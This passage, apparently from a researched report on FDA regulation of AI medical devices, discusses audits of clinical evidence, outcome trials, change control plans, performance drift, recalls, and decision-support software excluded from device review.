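Either way, prospective testing is uncommon. The share of summaries that mention more than one test site rose from 20% to over 50%, a change too large for errors of this size to explain. But companies may have become more likely both to use several sites and to mention them.

Another audit shows how much the results depend on definitions. In *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025) read the summaries of 717 radiology devices and found clinical testing in only 29% and tests that included a human user in 8%, although clinicians use most of these products.

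| Audit | Devices | Clinical testing | Prospective data |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting* | 691 | not counted | 7.7% |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903 | 55.9% | 5.9% |
| Loganathan and colleagues | 1,016 | not counted | under 20% |
| Li and colleagues | 1,227 | 54% | about 10% |
| Sivakumar and colleagues (radiology only) | 717 | 29% | 5% |

The focus on radiology cannot explain the gap between 29% and the figures above 50%. Radiology makes up about three-quarters of all devices, so a rate of 29% in radiology would give an overall figure of only about 46% even if every other device had clinical testing. The teams must have counted different things as clinical testing. A headline such as "only 29% of devices had clinical testing" therefore means little without the study's definition of clinical testing.

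### Missing studies or missing details?

The public summaries that Li and colleagues collected averaged 11 pages, while a full submission often runs to hundreds. A manufacturer may therefore have done a study that the summary doesn't mention.

3Shape ran clinical studies of its dental software but left the accuracy figures out of its summary, while the maker of the insulin app UpDoc did no clinical testing and so had no clinical results to publish.

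The low reporting rates for accuracy and demographics are mostly weak evidence about the testing itself. Software that detects or diagnoses disease has to meet special controls that call for accuracy tests, so the FDA has probably seen a sensitivity figure even when the summary omits it. For other products, sensitivity may not be the right measure. For example, an ultrasound machine that uses AI to sharpen its pictures does not sort patients into sick and healthy. Only 4.5% of the 691 summaries described the demographics of the people tested, but the companies behind the rest may well have recorded them.

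These figures are still good evidence of poor transparency. If a hospital with many elderly patients wants to know how a product performs in people over 75, it makes little practical difference whether the company never checked or never published the results. The hospital can ask the company for them, but it can't compare competing products unless every company agrees to share its results.

In 218 summaries, by contrast, the company itself states that there was no clinical study. It may still have tested the device in other ways, such as by measuring image quality on a test object, or studied it after clearance.

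The remaining 180 summaries do not mention whether the device had a study. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that companies had recalled 7.2% of these devices, compared with 7.8% of devices with no study and 2.6% of devices with one. Many of the 180 may therefore have had no study, although other differences between the groups, such as how many include hardware, could also explain the pattern.

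Newer summaries contain more detail about the people tested. Almarie and colleagues found that 43.5% of the summaries from 2024 gave the sex of the people tested and 15.5% gave race or ethnicity. An earlier review they cite found race or ethnicity for 3.6% of devices authorized through 2023. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting*, the share with separate results for patient groups rose from 2.5% before 2021 to 19.3% afterward. This could mean better testing, fuller summaries or both.

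### The search that found three outcome trials

Abulibdeh, Lunde and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked beyond the summaries' own descriptions for trials of 1,357 devices authorized through December 5, 2025. The search had three steps:

1. A program searched PubMed, a database of medical articles, for device and company names together with words such as "mortality" and "readmission".
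2. Another program collected ClinicalTrials.gov registration numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summary pages.
3. The researchers used those numbers to look for published results.

Thirty-four devices were linked to a registered trial. Twelve had posted results on the registry. Three had a trial whose main outcome was something that matters directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness or quality of life. Of the other 31 trials, 28 measured accuracy or another indirect sign of benefit, and three measured workflow.

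This method can miss trials. A company's summary cannot include the registration number of a trial that starts after clearance, and the company has no reason to mention a trial that a university later runs independently. Some researchers use registries other than ClinicalTrials.gov. The PubMed search depends on product names, which many abstracts leave out.

Abulibdeh and colleagues seem to have missed at least one very large trial. MASAI, a Swedish study of AI in breast cancer screening, tested an FDA-cleared product and is registered on ClinicalTrials.gov. They list no trial conducted solely in one country outside the United States, though their introduction cites an early report from MASAI. The product's name does not appear in the abstract of MASAI's final report, which may be why their PubMed search didn't find the trial.

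Three is therefore a minimum, and the exact count is much less certain than the general finding that outcome trials are rare. Even if the search had missed nine out of every ten outcome trials, the true number would be 30, or about 2% of devices. The objection about incomplete summaries is also weaker here, because a company that had shown its product saves lives would have a strong commercial reason to publish the result.

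The study had no comparison group of devices without AI, so it cannot show that the evidence for AI is unusually thin.

### Does every device need an outcome trial?

Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that the FDA should require registered prospective trials before clearing any class II or III AI device. They also propose trials after clearance, at several hospitals with at least 2,000 patients, to measure outcomes. The proposal would cover nearly everything on the FDA's list, including software that affects health only very indirectly.

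Image-denoising software, for example, removes the grain from a CT scan. A radiologist still reads the scan, another doctor decides on treatment, and the patient's health depends on many other things, so a trial would need a very large number of patients to detect any effect on survival. The main danger is that the software will smooth away a small tumor or create something that looks like one. A company can test for that directly by having radiologists read scans with known findings before and after denoising.

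IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image, has a much more direct effect. In its clinical study, it missed about one in eight patients who had more than mild disease. A clinic that follows its advice could leave a missed patient untreated until the next screening, a year later. IDx-DR could also help many people who would otherwise never get an eye exam, and an accuracy test cannot show which effect is larger. A trial could compare how many people with serious disease reach a specialist and get treatment in time with and without IDx-DR, which would not require waiting for patients to go blind.

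Triage software falls between the two. It doesn't make the diagnosis, but its value depends entirely on what the hospital does with the time it saves. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial that tested this at five hospital groups in England. The software, a version of qXR with European certification, analyzed 93,326 chest X-rays. On randomly chosen days, it also moved suspicious ones up the reading queue.

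| Median time from X-ray | Without prioritization | With prioritization |
|---|---|---|
| To the radiology report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |

The reports came 13 hours sooner, but the difference in time to diagnosis could easily have been due to chance. The researchers think the hospitals lacked the capacity to read the flagged X-rays at once and arrange the next tests. In an earlier study by members of the same team, staff read each X-ray immediately and could send the patient for a CT scan the same day, which cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32.

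A company that measured only the time to the report could have presented the same software as a success. For triage tools, it therefore makes sense to ask for at least one trial that follows patients through to diagnosis or treatment. The result would also depend on the hospitals, so one trial would not be enough to judge a tool for all of them.

### A large trial of a cleared product

The MASAI trial is an example of stronger evidence. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results for 105,934 women in Sweden. The trial used version 1.7 of Transpara, software from ScreenPoint Medical that scores each mammogram from 1 to 10. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* confirms that this version has FDA clearance.

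In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the AI group, two radiologists read the mammograms with a score of 10, and one radiologist read the rest. These radiologists could also see the software's marks.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group, with 44% less reading work in the AI group. A higher detection rate is not always a benefit, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening and before the next one is due. That number should be lower if the software helps find dangerous cancers earlier.

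| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept the AI method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the upper end of the interval was an 18% increase. The trial therefore showed that radiologists could do much less reading without a large increase in interval cancers. The lower rate with AI could be due to chance, so the trial did not show that AI reduces these cancers.

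One minimum size would not work for every trial. Two thousand patients might be plenty for studying a common outcome, but at these rates 2,000 women would have only three or four interval cancers, far too few to compare two screening methods.

### Other hospitals and other patients

A good result in Sweden may not hold in the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. Johns Hopkins began using Transpara in March 2024, and its researchers found no significant improvement in cancer detection or in the share of women called back for more tests. They compared results from before and after Transpara was introduced, so other changes at the hospital could have hidden a benefit. In a prospective study in South Korea, also with single readers, radiologists found more cancers when they used another AI system (5.70 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.01 without it).

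The same hospital has provided some of the best public evidence about patient groups. Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues analyzed 24,427 screening mammograms in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (2026). About a fifth of the women had had breast surgery or had a biopsy clip, a tiny marker that doctors leave in the breast after taking a sample.

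| | Neither | Prior surgery | Biopsy clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women without cancer whom the software rated "elevated" risk | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.2% |
| Women rated "elevated" who had cancer | 13.6% | 5.5% | 4.9% |
| Cancers rated "intermediate" or "elevated" | 92.1% | 90.5% | 90.0% |

False alarms at the highest risk level were about twice as common among women who had had surgery or had a clip. Based on ScreenPoint's guide, users would expect cancer in about 167 of every 1,000 women with an elevated score. Radiologists at Johns Hopkins found cancer in 136 per 1,000 such women with neither surgery nor a clip, and in about 49 per 1,000 of those with surgery or a clip. A radiologist who relied on the company's figure would overestimate the chance of cancer after an alert about a woman in the latter group.

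The researchers concluded that sensitivity was "preserved" in these women, but the surgery group had only 21 cancers and the clip group 20, so the true sensitivity in either group could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. The measure is also lenient, because it counts a cancer as caught if the mammogram scored high enough, even when the software marked the wrong spot. Radiologists missed 18 cancers in the study. The software gave 10 of those mammograms an intermediate or elevated score but marked the actual cancer in only three.

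Research on patient groups often has too few participants. Of the 34 trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found, 25 had no more than 500 participants. Nine of the 34 reported results for any subgroup, and three reported them by race or ethnicity. MASAI was large enough to show that the gain in sensitivity was consistent across ages and levels of breast density. The gain did not extend to the earliest cancers, which have not yet spread into nearby tissue.

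Even a large test at several hospitals may not predict how well a system will perform at the next one. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a Google system that researchers first tested on 115,973 stored mammograms from five British screening services. They found no systematic differences between demographic groups. They then ran the system on new mammograms at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care. The new images differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to reset the cutoff for flagging a case.

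## What happens after clearance, when the software changes or fails?

A company can change its software after clearance, and software can also become less accurate without any change. The FDA has detailed rules for changes. It learns about failures mainly from reports by companies and hospitals, and many of diagnostic software's errors never appear in those reports.

### When does a new version need a new 510(k)?

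The maker of a cleared device needs a new 510(k) for a major change in the intended use, or for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA set out this rule in its letter clearing UpDoc, the insulin app. The maker initially decides whether a change requires a new 510(k).

Correcting a typo in the manual would not need FDA review, but retraining a model often does, because the new version could give a different answer for any scan.

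A company that changes its own device can sometimes file a special 510(k), a shorter version of the traditional 510(k). Innolitics counted 12 of these among the 86 AI authorizations in the second quarter of 2026. Their median time to a decision was 29 days, compared with 170.5 days for traditional 510(k)s. In one case, the triage company Aidoc was moving a head-scan product toward a Linux-based cloud system, and in another, Imeka was extending its MRI software to adolescents.

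### Getting changes authorized in advance

A company that expects to retrain its model several times can ask the FDA to authorize the changes before it makes them. Congress allowed this in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The company submits a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the company can make the planned changes without another submission.

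The current advice is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued that August. A plan should have three parts:

- **The planned modifications:** what the company will change, and how well the device should perform afterward.
- **The modification protocol:** how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update.
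- **The impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change, how the company will control the risks, and what happens if it makes all the changes together.

The FDA's December 2024 version of the guidance has the same three parts. It recommends keeping to a limited number of specific changes that the company can test. Suitable changes include better accuracy from retraining, compatibility with new equipment, and improvements for a particular group of patients within the original population. The device must keep its intended use, and the FDA thinks most changes to the indications for use would be too hard to judge in advance.

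A plan can also cover software that updates itself, or that develops differently at each hospital. The FDA says it will consider such plans but suggests that companies set firm limits on what the automatic updates can do. In practice, companies generally lock their models once they are on the market, according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for overseeing adaptive medical AI.

Section 515C also requires a competitor that uses the device as a predicate to compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not one the maker has since changed under the plan. The changed version can become a predicate only after the FDA clears it in a later submission.

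### Example: adding a new brand of scanner

Suppose a company sells software that flags brain bleeds on CT scans. It tested the software on two brands of scanner and wants to add a third. Images from the new brand have a slightly different texture, so the company plans to retrain the model with some of them.

Before clearance, the company has to decide which scanners the plan covers, where the new scans will come from and who will judge whether each one shows a bleed. It also has to set performance targets. For example, it might promise to test the new version on 200 scans with bleeds from the new brand of scanner, and release it only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is above 80%. Specificity would need a similar target.

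If the software catches 174 of the 200 bleeds, sensitivity is 87% and the interval runs from about 82% to 91%, so the update passes. If it catches 168, sensitivity is 84%. That is still above 80%, but the interval starts at about 78%, so the update fails.

The company also needs to test the new version on the two old brands, because a model can get worse at its original task when it is retrained on new data. The 2024 guidance recommends comparing each update with both the previous version and the original, because small losses could add up. If the company compared each update only with the previous version and allowed a loss of two percentage points in sensitivity each time, five updates could all pass and together lower sensitivity by ten points.

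The table shows how the rules would apply to different versions of this project.

| What the company does | Can it release the update without a new 510(k)? |
|---|---|
| Retrains on the new brand and meets every target | Yes |
| Retrains on the new brand but misses a target | No. It should record the failure and not release the update |
| Meets the targets, but uses ordinary radiology reports as the reference standard instead of the promised expert panel | Probably not, because it did not follow its protocol |
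| Adds detection of skull fractures | No, because the plan does not cover a new finding |
| Offers the software for children when its clearance covers only adults | No, because the plan does not cover new patients |

The last three answers follow hypothetical cases in the 2024 guidance. In the closest case, software flags X-rays that show a misplaced feeding tube. The company can retrain the software and extend it to new X-ray machines under its plan, but it needs a new submission before the software can also flag collapsed lungs, even if it finds them just as accurately.

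A company that makes a significant change outside its plan and does not get clearance is selling an adulterated and misbranded device.

### Two plans in practice

UpDoc's plan allows the company to make five kinds of change: revising default settings, supporting more insulin products, expanding the existing dosing options, improving the screens and adding new ways to enter data. None of these changes may alter the device's intended use. According to the public summary, each change must meet "pre-specified acceptance criteria", but the summary does not give them, so a clinician cannot tell how accurate a new way of entering glucose readings would have to be.

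Fibresolve, from the California company IMVARIA, has a plan that covers changes to the model itself. The software analyzes chest CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Version 1 used only the scan, while version 2 adds a second kind of neural network and also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If the lung capacity measurement is missing, the software uses version 1.

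*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), a study partly by IMVARIA researchers, tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% |

Version 2 found three more patients with the disease and raised three fewer false alarms. Differences this small could be due to chance, but the plan required only that version 2 meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity and that the company rule out a drop of more than ten percentage points in either. The 95% interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, so version 2 passed easily.

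The ten-point margin is generous for software that starts at 41%, since a drop that large would mean missing about eight more of the 83 patients. Using the same patients makes the comparison more precise because any difference must come from the software. But the company had already tested version 1 on this group before it developed version 2, and the FDA discourages this kind of reuse in its 2022 guidance on detection software.

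### How many AI devices have a plan?

Most AI-enabled devices do not have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), although counts differ. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues studied three years of authorizations in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), and Eglovitch reported their results in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026).

| Count | Period | AI devices | With a plan |
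|---|---|---|---|
| Dabek and colleagues | 2023 to 2025 | 794 | 43 (5.4%) |
| Almarie and colleagues | 2024 | 168 | 28 (16.7%) |
| Innolitics | April to June 2026 | 86 | 12 (14.0%) |

*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a preprint, found 22 radiology devices with plans in 2025. Adding the 28 from 2024 gives 50, more than the 43 that Dabek and colleagues found in all specialties over three years. The teams may have used different definitions. A summary can mention a plan that the FDA authorized earlier, as one of Innolitics' 12 does. The FDA's database and the device's own summary also disagreed for nine of the 34 radiology devices in the preprint.

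Dabek and colleagues wrote that unidentified barriers must be discouraging companies. One may be that a plan covers only changes the company can foresee when it applies. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* describes this limit as a particular problem for innovative AI. Another may be that a special 510(k) is already fairly quick, so a company that expects one small update in the next two years might reasonably prefer a 29-day review to writing and defending a plan.

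Hospitals also need to know when the software changes. Among plans with a public description of how the company would notify users, 70% relied at least partly on changes to the labeling or instructions, 33% mentioned a notice in the software itself, and 30% mentioned direct correspondence. A radiologist who doesn't reread the instructions could miss an update that changes how often the software raises false alarms.

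### How accuracy can fall when the software stays the same

Performance drift is a change in how well a device works over time. It can happen even to a locked model, because its accuracy depends on the scans it receives as well as on the software.

The equipment can change. If a hospital buys a scanner that produces smoother images, small bleeds may look different from the ones in the training data.

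The patients can also change. Suppose the software catches 95% of large bleeds and 70% of small ones. At a hospital where 80% of bleeds are large, its overall sensitivity is 90%:

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.90

The hospital then starts scanning more people after minor falls, and only 40% of the bleeds are now large:

0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.80

The software now misses twice as large a share of bleeds, even though it is exactly as good at finding each kind as before.

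Changes in how staff use the software can also affect patients. Staff might start running it on patients who have just had brain surgery, though the company never tested it on them. Or radiologists might come to trust it so much that they leave unflagged scans until the end of the shift. Patients whose bleeds the software missed would then wait longer, even though its accuracy hadn't changed.

A hospital can look for drift without knowing the right answers by tracking how many scans the software flags. This detects a rise in false alarms better than a rise in missed disease. Suppose a hospital does 1,000 head scans a month, 20 of which show a bleed, and the software normally flags about 120. If a new scanner raised that to 180, the hospital would notice quickly. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, the software would flag two fewer scans a month, and the monthly total normally varies by about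 ten by chance. To detect the missed bleeds, the hospital would have to compare the software's answers with the radiologists' final reports every month.

### From a missed bleed to a recall

Suppose the software misses a bleed because of the new scanner. The scan waits three hours in the ordinary queue, and the patient suffers lasting brain damage. Under federal reporting rules, several things should then happen:

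1. The hospital reports a serious injury to the manufacturer within 10 working days if the device may have caused or contributed to it. It reports a death to the FDA as well. Individual doctors may report problems but do not have to.
2. The manufacturer reports deaths and serious injuries to the FDA within 30 days of learning about them. It must also report a malfunction that did no harm if the same malfunction would be likely to cause death or serious injury in the future.
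3. The FDA adds the manufacturer's report to a public database called MAUDE. A report shows that somebody suspected a problem, not that the device caused the injury.
4. The manufacturer investigates. If it fixes the product to reduce a risk to health, it generally has to tell the FDA within 10 working days.
5. If the product violates the law, the FDA treats the fix as a recall and ranks it by danger, with class I the most serious.

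Companies can often carry out a software recall by issuing an update or a new warning, so customers do not always have to send the product back. Most recalls are voluntary, but the FDA can order one if a device would probably cause serious harm or death.

The process depends on someone connecting the injury with the software. The radiologist who finally opens the scan sees a bleed and calls the surgeon. The patient's record shows a late diagnosis, which a busy night or a short-staffed department could also have caused.

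Even a hospital that notices the miss may not think the device has malfunctioned, because even good software misses some bleeds. If drift doubles the number of misses, each extra one looks like those the company disclosed, and the fault is visible only in the total. *AEGIS* argues that the FDA's database cannot capture this kind of gradual decline because the decline is not a reportable event. A miss that contributed to a death could still be reportable, but the report would describe one patient and not the trend.

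Adverse event reports are better at revealing mechanical failures and crashes than a slow loss of accuracy, because a broken machine is much easier to report. If a scanner's table drops during an exam, everyone in the room knows what happened.

### What the recall records show

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched the 950 devices on the FDA's AI list to the agency's recall database in November 2024. They found recalls for 60 devices, or 6.3%. Those devices had 182 recall events in total, counting a recall that covered more than one device once for each.

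| Cause | Recall events | Units affected |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic or measurement errors | 109 | 935,063 |
| Delay or loss of function | 44 | 755,647 |
| Physical hazards | 14 | 8,192 |
| Biochemical hazards | 13 | 76,257 |

The companies assigned these causes themselves, and the study does not show how many of the problems came from the AI. Many AI-enabled devices are large machines with one or two AI features, so a measurement error could come from a sensor or from ordinary software.

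Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43.4%) happened within a year of clearance, about twice the share reported for 510(k) devices in general. Short follow-up could explain some of this, because many AI devices were new in 2024 and a device that has been on sale for a year can only have had an early recall. The early peak still seems to be real, because it also appears in the researchers' estimates that allow for different lengths of follow-up. They estimated that 96.6% of devices had no recall after one year, 93.5% after three years and 91.8% after five. About 3.4% of devices therefore had a first recall in their first year, compared with roughly 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that.

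At the end of the study, 108 of the recall events were still open, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years. A company may send out a fix before the FDA formally closes a recall, so an open recall does not necessarily mean that hospitals are still using a faulty version.

### Do clinical studies prevent recalls?

Lee and colleagues also found that recalls were more common among devices whose public summaries reported no clinical validation. After adjustment for type of company, year of clearance and medical specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for these devices (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies as for others (2.4 to 14.6). Public companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recall events and 98.7% of the recalled units.

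The researchers suggest that the 510(k) process may overlook early failures, and that investors may push public companies to launch products too soon. Both are possible, but this was a cross-sectional study, which compares existing records and cannot show what caused the differences.

The type of device could explain at least part of the result. Scanners have many parts that can fail, and the FDA may accept image-quality measurements for them instead of a clinical study. To see how this could mislead, suppose there are 2,000 devices, and companies recall 10% of the scanners and 2% of the software programs, whether or not the device had a study.

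| | Without a study | With a study |
|---|---|---|
| Scanners | 800, of which 80 recalled | 200, of which 20 recalled |
| Software programs | 200, of which 4 recalled | 800, of which 16 recalled |
| All devices | 1,000, of which 84 recalled (8.4%) | 1,000, of which 36 recalled (3.6%) |

Here, devices without a study are recalled at more than twice the rate of devices with one, even though the studies did not affect recalls. Adjusting for medical specialty would not solve this problem, because scanners and image-reading software both count as radiology.

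Publicly traded companies include the largest scanner manufacturers, which have more units in use and therefore more chances to discover a fault. They may also have larger departments to look for faults. The study did not adjust for the number of units sold. A small company with no recalls might have an excellent product, or it might have few customers and little information about how well the product works.

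The categories are also uncertain because a summary can omit a study. The researchers could not count software fixes that companies released without calling them recalls, so their count may miss many of the errors in standalone AI.

The later study by Ren and colleagues also found fewer recalls among devices with a clinical study, so the pattern is probably not due to chance. A better test of the explanation would compare similar products, such as triage programs with and without a prospective study, and account for how many hospitals use each one.

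Lee and colleagues propose that the FDA require prospective testing before clearance, or grant clearances that expire unless the company provides confirming data. Because recalls peak early, an expiring clearance would require the company to show how the device performed during its riskiest period. It would be less useful against drift that begins years later, unless the company had to renew the clearance regularly.

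### Does the FDA need more power to monitor AI?

The FDA already has some power to demand evidence after clearance. It can order surveillance studies for certain class II and class III devices, such as those whose failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. It can make monitoring one of the special controls for a category of device. Under section 515C, it can also require that a change plan include performance requirements and a duty to notify if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

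None of these amounts to routine monitoring of every AI device. The powers in section 515C apply only to companies that choose to have a plan. The preprint on radiology plans found no description of continuous performance monitoring in the public summaries, and no threshold for how much drift would trigger retraining. Some companies may have put these details in the confidential plan.

On September 30, 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in actual use. In *Request for Comments*, Newberger (2025) quotes the agency's interest in "identifying and managing performance drift, such as detecting changes in input and output". According to In Compliance Magazine's *FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the topics included performance measures, data sources, how people interact with the AI, and what should trigger a response.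 Knobbe Martens' *How to Measure Performance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the agency asked because current evaluation methods are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change.

Comments were due by December 1, 2025. The request did not create any new duties for companies.

Congress has been trying to find out whether the FDA needs new legal powers. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the FDA identify specific changes in law that would help it oversee AI devices and report them to Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress then ordered a narrower report on any new authority the FDA needs to monitor the performance and safety of AI devices in use. The report was due within 90 days of the agency's fiscal 2026 funding becoming law, which happened in November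 2025, so the deadline fell in February 2026. The Congressional Research Service described the order in June but did not say whether the FDA had delivered the report.

Some people think the existing powers are enough, or that new monitoring should be limited. Coleman (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, argues for concentrating monitoring on devices whose output is unpredictable and could lead to meaningful harm. Other devices could stay under the ordinary medical device safety rules, so companies would not have to monitor low-risk products.

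If "unpredictable" covers only models that learn or give varying answers, a rule for unpredictable devices would leave out most of the AI devices now in use, including many whose accuracy can drift. For example, one could call a locked triage program predictable because it always gives the same answer for the same scan, yet it may miss twice as many bleeds after a hospital's patients change.

Monitoring would also depend on hospitals. The manufacturer knows which version of the software each customer has, but the hospital has the radiologists' reports and later diagnoses needed to check its accuracy. The FDA's powers apply mainly to manufacturers, so even if Congress required them all to measure accuracy after sale, they would still need hospitals to collect and share that information.

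## Which medical AI reaches patients without FDA review?

Some medical AI goes unreviewed because Congress excluded it from the legal definition of a device. Other tools are devices, but the FDA does not enforce its requirements for them or has exempted their type from 510(k) review. Hospitals also build models for their own patients, and the law on those is less clear. The reason a tool goes unreviewed determines who could require a review.

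| Why there is no review | Example | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Congress excluded the software | A program that lists guideline treatments for a patient with heart failure | A new law or, for decision support, an order from the health secretary |
| The FDA does not enforce its requirements | A program that recommends one antibiotic | A change in FDA policy |
| The FDA exempted the type of device | Many class I products | A change to the exemption |
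| A hospital built it for its own patients | A model that reads the hospital's CT scans | Unclear; Congress could write a specific rule |

### What Congress excluded in 2016

The 21st Century Cures Act, which became law in December 2016, removed five kinds of software function from the device definition. The Congressional Research Service lists them:

- administrative support for a health care facility
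- encouraging a healthy lifestyle, if this is unrelated to a disease
- electronic patient records
- transferring, storing, converting or displaying certain data and results
- some clinical decision support, meaning software that gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient's care

The exclusions apply to individual functions, so a product can be partly excluded. If a record system stores doctors' notes and also analyzes heart tracings, only the analysis is a device function.

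Decision support is the hardest category to define, because it can directly affect treatment. The law excludes it only if it meets all four criteria in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from an in vitro diagnostic device (one that tests samples such as blood), or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system, such as heart sensors.
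2. It is intended to display, analyze or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical studies and practice guidelines.
3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software to diagnose or treat an individual patient.

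Even if decision support software meets all four criteria, the health secretary can bring it back under device law. To do so, the secretary must give notice, take public comment, and issue a formal order finding that the function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

AI software can meet the criteria. For the fourth, the FDA recommends telling the professional what information the software uses, how the developer built and tested it, and whether any of the patient's data are missing.

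In one of the agency's examples, a program trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, based on the patient's record and the radiologist's report. The doctor has plenty of time to consider the suggestions but does not know which facts the program took from the record or which of them mattered most. The program is therefore a device. None of the four criteria sets a minimum accuracy, and the program could meet them all and need no review if it explained the same suggestions better.

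### Why image-reading software cannot qualify

Software that analyzes medical images fails the first criterion, however clear its explanations are. The FDA counts CT scans, X-rays, ultrasound, MRI, pathology slides and skin photographs as medical images. It also counts pictures taken for other reasons if the software analyzes them for a medical purpose, such as checking a holiday photo for melanoma.

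What matters is the type of data, so two programs can deal with the same illness and have a different legal status:

| Can qualify for the exclusion | Cannot qualify |
|---|---|
| Uses a radiologist's written report | Analyzes the scan |
| Uses a heart report with a doctor's diagnosis | Analyzes the heart tracing |
| Uses one glucose result from a laboratory | Analyzes readings from a continuous glucose monitor |

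Repeated measurements are harder to classify. The FDA treats several blood tests taken over 24 hours to check for a heart attack as a pattern, so software that analyzes them doesn't qualify for the exclusion. But software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry results and suggests intravenous fluids does qualify. The agency acknowledges a continuum between a single sample and continuous sampling.

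This rule keeps some text-based tools off the FDA's list of AI devices, which helps explain why the list contains so much imaging software. If one program finds a lung nodule on a scan and another reads the radiologist's report and lists follow-up tests, only the first is certain to be a device. The rule does not explain why companies develop so much radiology software. Nobody knows how many text-based tools it keeps off the list, because companies can sell excluded software without filing anything with the FDA.

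### What changed for decision support in 2026

The FDA first issued final guidance on the four criteria in 2022. Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the guidance added conditions not in the law and held back useful software, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The agency replaced the guidance on January 6, 2026, without asking for public comment, as the National Law Review noted. It issued a small correction later that month.

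The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA still interprets the third criterion as covering options, so a program that gives one specific answer is a device. But the agency no longer intends to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples show how a small change in the software can bring it back under review:

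| FDA does not intend to enforce | FDA continues to oversee |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts heart problems in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends an antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyzes spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Drafts a report and suggests a diagnosis from a radiologist's findings | Also analyzes the image |
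| Recommends either conservative care or a surgeon for chronic back pain | Recommends care for back pain after an injury |

There is a good argument for the change. If only one antibiotic suits a patient, adding two unsuitable ones to the list helps nobody.

Someone has to know that only one option is appropriate. If the software overlooks an allergy and its single recommendation is wrong, it doesn't meet the condition for the FDA to leave it alone, but no FDA reviewer checks this before sale. The guidance warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, and a doctor who sees only one suggestion has no other to compare it with.

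Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the revisions incremental. That is fair for image analysis and urgent decisions, where the FDA kept its position, but the change is larger for makers of risk calculators and treatment recommenders that use ordinary patient records.

### A sepsis warning in a patient record

A hospital's record system might scan test results and doctors' notes and alert a nurse when a patient may have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that can kill within hours.

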